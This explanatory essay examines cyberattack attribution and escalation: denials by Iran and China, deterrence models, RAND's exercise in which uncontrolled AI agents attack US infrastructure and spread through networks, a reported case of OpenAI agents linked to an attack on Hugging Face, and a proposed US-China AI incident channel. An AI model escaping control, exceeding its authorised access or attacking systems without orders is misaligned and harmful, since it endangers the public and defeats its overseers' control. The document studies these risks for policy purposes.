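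Endorsement by others can make an attribution more convincing, especially to people who distrust the accuser. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), by Grieco and colleagues, found that an international institution's backing increased Americans' support for military action mainly among those who valued the institution and had little confidence in the president. The study measured support for using force, not belief in an attribution, so the result may not carry over fully. If it does, a joint statement with allies about the water attacks would be most persuasive to Americans who distrust their own government, but would do little to persuade people who also distrust the allies.

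It also matters whether the person who confirms a claim had a reason to deny it. In experiments Adam Berinsky published in 2017, corrections of false rumours about the Democrats' health-care law were most effective when they came from a Republican politician, who would have gained from letting the rumours spread. Mayor George of Braham is a similar witness, because he was running for state office as a Republican when he contradicted a Republican president. But he was repeating what state and federal officials had told him, so he may have been persuasive without adding any evidence.

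Independent confirmation requires someone with separate evidence. Microsoft could have provided it in the French case, since it had reportedly connected Iran with the attack at least two weeks before the announcement. It declined to comment, so the public can't tell whether it used its own data or data from the same investigators. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the accusation "does not surprise us", according to CNA's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*. His remark was political support, and we can't tell from it whether American agencies had checked the servers.

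None of these experiments gave people a technical report and measured whether it changed their minds. Most people couldn't assess a list of server addresses, so published evidence probably persuades them through specialists who can, and whom reporters call for comment, as the FBI learned after the Sony attack. Kristen Eichensehr argues in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that international law should require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim, a standard that suits these specialists. Anonymous briefings about Iran and the water plants don't meet this standard. France's report partly does, because security firms that saw the same servers could compare their records.

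### Denials and counter-accusations

Blick's *L'Iran nie toute cyberattaque contre des frigos français* reports that Iran rejected the French accusation as "unfounded" and "unilateral". Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, mocked a government "unable to manage fridges". Its ambassador in Paris told The Wall Street Journal that if Iran had such capabilities, it would not use them against European countries, and that the United States or Israel would be more likely targets. He hinted that another country might be responsible.

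The ambassador's point about motive deserves some weight, since even the C4 describes Israel and the United States as Shahid Kaveh's main targets, but it is weak because the attack needed little capability. Specialists told Reuters it looked easy, and some of the refrigerators ran outdated software. Iran also published nothing that an investigator could test. An innocent government could offer to examine the Iranian addresses and share what it found, though it might refuse out of pride or secrecy.

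China has answered American accusations at greater length. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into the office networks of energy, water and other infrastructure companies so that it could disrupt their operations in a future crisis. They said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports that year calling Volt Typhoon an American fabrication. In the first, the center linked Volt Typhoon to a criminal ransomware group and suggested that American agencies had invented the Chinese threat to win larger budgets.

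An outsider can check parts of this dispute. Microsoft and other companies published their own technical accounts of the group's methods. Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, has publicly described how investigators found the intruders, who had been in its electricity and water utility for more than 300 days. The intrusions themselves would be very hard to invent, because so many separate organisations would have to take part.

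The link to Beijing is harder to confirm, since it depends partly on intelligence that the United States hasn't published. Even if the Chinese report is right that a ransomware group had used some of the same internet addresses, that would prove little, because different attackers can use the same machine. Volt Typhoon also showed little interest in ransom, and a ransomware gang would be unlikely to wait five years without asking for money.

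The third Chinese report cited Marble, a CIA program whose code WikiLeaks published in 2017. Marble disguises text inside malware, and its code includes examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. Anyone can confirm this in the leaked code. Marble is another reason to discount the traces of Farsi that France found. But the leak doesn't show that anyone used Marble in the Volt Typhoon intrusions, and the American case against China doesn't depend on stray Chinese words.

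Chinese accusations against the United States have often been difficult to test. In 2024 Dakota Cary, then at the security firm SentinelOne, found that many of them recycled leaked American documents and lacked the technical detail others would need to verify them. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games. The United States does spy on China, so the accusation could be true, but outsiders can't easily verify a name on a wanted notice, whichever country issues it.

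The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting to the Volt Typhoon attacks at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, when they linked the attacks to American support for Taiwan. If the account is accurate, it is better evidence of Chinese responsibility than anything in the public advisories. But it comes from unnamed people describing remarks that the American side found indirect and somewhat ambiguous, so outsiders can't check it any better than they can check the briefings about Iran.

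## How attribution affects escalation

A government that has just been attacked may have to respond before it knows who did it. In 2025 RAND explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each with different participants, who played senior national security officials advising the US president.

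### One attack, three possible culprits

In the first turn, someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

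During the first turn, participants favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Favoured response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

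Participants thought the United States could not both rush forces towards Taiwan and work with China to secure networks, and that a compromise might fail at both. If it sent the forces, China would have little reason to help. If it started by telling China what it knew about compromised American systems, and China turned out to be the attacker, the United States would have helped the enemy.

They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Some of these measures could still be regretted, because isolating a data centre cuts off its customers, and a rival might mistake sudden work on military communications for preparations for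 war.

Participants leaned towards more aggressive responses when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, so uncertainty did not always make them cautious. Investigators who can't name the attacker could therefore still reduce the risk of escalation by showing that the attack is over.

The exercise is a good source of problems to plan for, but weak evidence of what a real government would do. The four groups had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Each run took two hours. Smith and colleagues don't report how many people favoured each response. Every group began without knowing who was responsible, so there was no better-informed group to compare them with. The second turn followed a script and nobody played China, so a group that wanted to confront China couldn't find out how it would have reacted.

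### How sure is sure enough?

A simple calculation shows why a small doubt about the culprit can change the decision. Suppose that retaliation gains a government B if it hits the real attacker and costs it C if it hits someone else. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliation pays on average only when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C/(B + C)

If hitting the wrong country does three times as much harm as hitting the right one does good, C is 3B and the threshold is 75 per cent.

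Suppose that investigators are 80 per cent sure of a suspect, but have assumed that somebody ordered the attack. Retaliation is worth 0.8B − 0.2 × 3B, or 0.2B. They then accept a 10 per cent chance that AI agents attacked without an order. The suspect's probability falls to 0.9 × 80 per cent, or 72 per cent, and the value of retaliation falls to −0.12B, although nothing about the suspect has changed. In this example, a 6.25 per cent chance of an uninstructed AI attack is enough to lower the suspect's probability to the 75 per cent threshold for retaliation.

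The threshold depends on the response, so a government doesn't need the same certainty for everything. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Harm if wrong, compared with gain if right | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Privately ask the suspect for an explanation | One quarter | 20% |
| Impose limited sanctions | Equal | 50% |
| Disable the suspect's servers | Three times | 75% |
| Bomb the suspect's hackers | Nineteen times | 95% |

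A government that is 72 per cent sure can still do the first two. The calculation does not show whether a response is legal, and the law on countermeasures limits what a victim may do even when it has identified the right country.

The rule also leaves out the choice to wait. At 80 per cent, immediate retaliation has an expected value of 0.2B. If another week of work would establish who carried out the attack, and the government then retaliated only against a guilty suspect, the expected value would be 0.8B. Waiting is therefore better unless delay would reduce that value by more than 0.6B, as it might if the attackers were about to strike again. Investigators can rarely promise an answer within a week, and a government can't put a reliable number on B or C in the middle of a crisis. The comparison is still a useful way to test an official's claim that the evidence is good enough to act on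 now.

### Why better attribution can weaken deterrence

The rule treats the attack as something that has already happened, but potential attackers may know roughly how sure the victim has to be and plan accordingly. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation mathematically.

In one model, several potential attackers each decide whether to attack one defender. The defender then receives a signal that may point to one of them, rightly or wrongly, or may miss an attack. She wants to retaliate only against the guilty party, so she considers both the signal and how likely each suspect was to attack in the first place.

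What deters an attacker is the difference that attacking makes to its chance of punishment. It will attack if

x > L × (r₁ − r₀)

where x is what it gains from the attack, L is what retaliation would cost it, r₁ is its chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks, and r₀ is its chance of suffering retaliation if it doesn't. Punishing innocent suspects raises r₀ and so weakens deterrence. A country that expects the blame anyway has less reason to hold back.

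Baliga and colleagues point out that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts to it from the others. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too. AI agents that attack without orders could have the same effect. If they often broke into power companies, any given break-in could more plausibly be their work, and a state would face less risk of retaliation for attempting one.

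In the model, detecting more attacks always helps if it doesn't make the attackers harder to tell apart. Reducing false alarms also always helps. So does missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong party for it, because wrong attributions make the defender doubt correct ones too.

Other improvements can backfire, such as detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. Suppose a defender retaliates only when she is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. If 80 of every 100 alarms pointing to state A are correct, she retaliates. New sensors then add 30 alarms pointing to A, of which only 12 are correct. If she can't tell the new alarms from the old ones, her confidence in each falls to 92 in 130, or 71 per cent, and she stops retaliating after any of them.

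Seeking too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose that over 180 weeks, A attacks in 80 weeks and not in the other 100. All 80 attacks set off an alarm pointing to A, and so do 20 attacks by others in the weeks when A is quiet. The defender can't tell A's attacks from the others, but 80 per cent certainty is enough for her, so she retaliates every time. She then buys a better forensic test, which proves A's guilt in 50 of the 100 cases and leaves the other 50 in doubt.

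| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which she retaliates | All 100, at 80% certainty | The 50 proven cases |
| Cases in which she does not | None | The 50 doubtful ones, where A is 60% likely to be guilty |
| A's chance of retaliation if it attacks | 100% | 62.5% |
| A's chance of retaliation if it doesn't | 20% | 0% |
| Difference, which is what deters A | 80 points | 62.5 points |

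The test helps the defender respond better to individual attacks, because she never retaliates against A for something it didn't do. But A now goes unpunished for 30 of its 80 attacks, which makes attacking more tempting. This simplifies the full model, in which A's extra attacks would also make it more suspect.

The defender could avoid the problem by committing in advance to retaliate in some doubtful cases. Baliga and colleagues find that such commitments can improve deterrence, but that promising more retaliation after every signal is not always best. A promise to punish A on very weak evidence would mostly make the defender more likely to punish A when it is innocent.

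Slides published by NSI (2019), which present the same work, advise concentrating retaliation on the adversaries that are easiest to deter instead of the most aggressive ones, because threats are wasted on a country that will attack regardless. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, which the same three researchers wrote for general readers, makes a related point, warning that a policy aimed only at China and Russia would tempt others to attack and risk hitting the wrong party.

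The model explains deterrence better than escalation. Retaliation ends the game, but a real country may hit back, particularly if it was innocent. The model's penalty for a mistaken strike therefore has to represent everything that follows, including a possible war.

### When to keep quiet about a known attacker

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) instead models the decision of whether to blame the attacker publicly. Its co-authors include Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for his work on how rivals learn to cooperate.

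In one game-theoretic model of blame, an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to assign blame or tolerate the attack. The attacker may be vulnerable to blame, for example because the victim has evidence that would convince others and a punishment it could carry out. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, and each side acts on its beliefs about what the other knows.

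Tolerating an attack can be rational even when the victim is sure who did it. Suppose that blaming the attacker would gain the victim 2 points if the attacker is vulnerable and lose it 4 if not, because the accusation would fail and make the victim look weak. On average, the victim gains from blaming only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds 4/(2 + 4), or 67 per cent. Because this threshold applies to the attacker's vulnerability rather than its guilt, better forensic evidence helps only if it makes the accusation more effective.

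Edwards and colleagues also ask when an accident or a mischievous third party could upset a stable peace. Two rivals may leave each other's power grids alone because each expects the other to identify and blame it. If a third country attacks one grid and plants evidence against the rival, the victim may wrongly blame the rival. An uninstructed AI attack could lead to the same mistake. The more confident a government is in its attribution, the less likely it may be to consider either possibility.

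In a University of Michigan press release by Moore, Axelrod said he hoped the model would help policymakers find gaps in their knowledge and estimate the important quantities before an attack. That is a realistic use. A minister can learn from the model that she needs to know whether Iran is vulnerable to blame, though she will have to find the answer elsewhere.

### Evidence from games and surveys

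Officials in war games have often been reluctant to escalate over computer attacks. *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), by Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the US Naval War College, analysed games that American officials and military experts played there between 2011 and 2016. In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, apparently because they worried that a cyberattack might escalate the conflict.

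These games are better evidence than a two-hour exercise because the pattern appeared over several years and with different players. But the organisers did not design them to test attribution. That would have required giving some groups a clear culprit and others a doubtful one, while keeping everything else the same.

Survey experiments can do this, though usually with members of the public. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) described hypothetical attacks to people and varied the method, the damage, the certainty of the attribution and how long it took. Support for retaliation fell when an attack was more covert, meaning that identifying the attacker was harder or took longer. This agrees with the experiment by Jardine, Porter and Shandler.

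Deaths also strongly affect public support for retaliation. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television reports of conventional or computer attacks on infrastructure. Among the computer attacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. This finding suggests that the 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would put a president under heavy public pressure to respond, while the stopped pump in Braham, Minnesota, would not.

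Results on the method of attack are less useful here. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a computer attack than for a conventional one with the same effects. Like respondents in the other surveys, they were reacting to a short description. They faced no real deaths, received no intelligence briefing and had no responsibility for the consequences.

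Together, the surveys suggest that a firm attribution increases public support for retaliation. They can't show whether it makes governments more likely to retaliate. Leaders also know things about the military balance that respondents don't, and they can keep an attribution secret.

### Restraint and the useful excuse

Some argue that firm attribution restrains governments, because it stops them from retaliating against the wrong country and lets them choose a response that fits the culprit. Others argue that it pushes governments to respond, because leaders can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

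SOLAR SUNRISE, a series of intrusions into Pentagon computers in February 1998, illustrates the first view. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected that Iraq was behind the intrusions. Investigators traced them to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. If officials had acted on their first suspicion, the United States might have punished Iraq for something the teenagers did.

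An older example supports the second view. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew, but the government kept quiet. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2016), Austin Carson argues that both superpowers hid the Soviet role to keep the war limited. If the public had found out that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, leaders in Washington would have faced pressure to fight the Soviet Union.

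Public attribution can also provoke the accused. On 7 September 2022 Albania blamed Iran for that summer's destructive attack on its government computers, cut off diplomatic relations and ordered Iran's diplomats to leave. Attackers hit Albanian systems again within days. The FBI and CISA judged that the second attack was probably retaliation for the attribution and the break in relations. The case shows that public attribution can prolong a dispute. It doesn't show that attribution is likely to start a war, because nobody died and the exchange went no further.

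These examples are easier to reconcile than the two views, because SOLAR SUNRISE shows the benefit of identifying an attacker, while Korea and Albania show the risk of naming one publicly. A government that privately knows who was responsible can avoid attacking the wrong party and still decide how much to disclose, so investigating thoroughly and publishing selectively will usually carry the least risk. Similarly, because no culprit has been formally named for the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, Washington does not have to announce a specific response, although it was already at war with the main suspect.

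Secrecy has its own risks. If a leader repeatedly uses doubt as an excuse, attackers may conclude that they can carry on, which is the failure of deterrence that Baliga and colleagues describe. Leaks like the one just before France's accusation against Iran also make the excuse unreliable, because a government that plans to stay silent may not be able to.

Evidence that no government ordered an attack probably reduces the risk of escalation, whether or not anyone publishes it, because it removes the reason to retaliate without making a leader look weak. A government that did order an attack might therefore want to fake such evidence.

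### A state that blames its own AI

Suppose a state's military shuts down a rival's water plant, and the state then blames an AI agent that it says escaped from a research laboratory. Governments have told false accident stories before. In May 1960, the United States said that a weather research plane had strayed over the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered the wreckage of a spy plane. An attack blamed on an AI agent would leave no pilot to capture, so a similar story might last longer.

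Genuine accidents can look suspicious too. On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan without hurting anyone. Two days later India admitted that it had fired the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and asked for a joint investigation but didn't get one. That August, India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Its explanation had changed from a technical malfunction to human error, although the launch does seem to have been an accident. An honest government that has lost control of an AI agent may also get its first account wrong.

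A state's unsupported claim that its AI agents malfunctioned is weak evidence, because a guilty state can easily say the same. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agents acted without orders and a 90 per cent chance that the state sent them. Suppose it also expects an innocent state always to claim a malfunction, and a guilty state to do so half the time. An innocent state is then twice as likely as a guilty one to make the claim, so hearing it raises the chance that the agents acted without orders to only about 18 per cent.

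A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the attack is more persuasive. If 60 per cent of innocent states would send one and only 3 per cent of guilty states would, the chance that the sender is innocent rises to 69 per cent. But if guilty states learned that an early warning helps them escape blame, perhaps 15 per cent of them would send one while the attack was under way, and the same warning would raise the chance to only 31 per cent.

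The victim should therefore look for things that a guilty state would be reluctant to do. It could ask the state to stop the agents immediately, pay for the damage, and let outsiders compare the agents' records with the victim's logs. A military that was hiding an order would have to falsify all the records consistently. It might instead refuse access and cite secrecy, but an innocent military might also refuse, as India did when it declined a joint investigation.

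If the victim insisted on compensation for any attack by a state's own agents, whether or not somebody ordered it, the state would have less incentive to lie. The victim could reserve retaliation for attacks it believes somebody ordered. If it retaliated just as hard after an accident, no state would have a reason to report one.

A victim may also publicly accept a story it doesn't believe. This pretence could serve both governments, as it did in Korea, if the attack has stopped and both want to avoid a fight. But it would leave the wrong explanation in the public record, and the attacker would know that the story worked.

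### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Many participants in RAND's exercise wanted to be able to talk to China about a rogue AI agent, and all four groups thought setting up a back channel before a crisis would help. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept export controls on computer chips out of the discussion. The two governments announced an agreement less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

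Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are almost the same:

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Both "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | Both agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

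The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. Neither statement defines an incident, which is a more serious problem. The agreement to establish a channel also doesn't guarantee that the channel will work.

On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)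 noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", but the day after the Shenzhen meeting he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

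Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both countries kept to this, a person could at least question an attribution before a major retaliatory strike. But the agreement as he described it doesn't define "major", and a cyberattack on a power company might not qualify. A person who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation also may not question it.

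Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

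These thresholds could be combined, with technical staff exchanging notices about any unauthorised access and passing serious cases to their superiors. A channel limited to cases of serious harm would carry no warning while an intruder is inside a plant but hasn't yet touched the pumps, which is when a warning is most useful. However, a low threshold would require each government to admit many embarrassing failures to a rival.

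Neither government can report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo told VOA that both would first need to require big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Even a very fast channel would not have helped during the nine days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Suppose that agents from an American company's test have broken into a Chinese water utility. A useful first message might contain the following:

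| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | "AI agents from a company's test entered this utility's network at 02:19 Beijing time and may have changed pump settings." |
| How sure the sender is | "We have high confidence that the agents are the company's. We have found no order to attack, but have checked only some of the records." |
| What the sender has done | "The company stopped its agents at 05:40. Copies may still be running on one rented server." |
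| What the receiver should do | "Block these addresses, switch the pumps to manual control and save the logs." |
| What comes next | "Our engineers are available now. We will send an update in six hours even if we have learned nothing new." |

The utility can act on the message and check it against its own logs. If the addresses and times match, the Chinese government has some reason to believe the rest. The sender should not say that nobody ordered the attack until someone has investigated, since a later correction would make every future message less credible. It can also leave out how the agents escaped, since the receiver doesn't need that to protect the pumps. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

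The victim might have to write first. In that case, without accusing anyone, China could send the addresses and times, ask whether the United States recognised them, and request that American companies preserve their records.

Past channels between the United States and China have often failed when the two governments were angriest. China suspended talks on preventing military accidents at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Relations are still fragile. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's remote access to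 advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

China and the US have resumed their military talks, and their armed forces also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel would be more likely to stay open during a dispute if engineers used it every week for minor incidents and both governments agreed in advance that answering a message would not count as a diplomatic concession.
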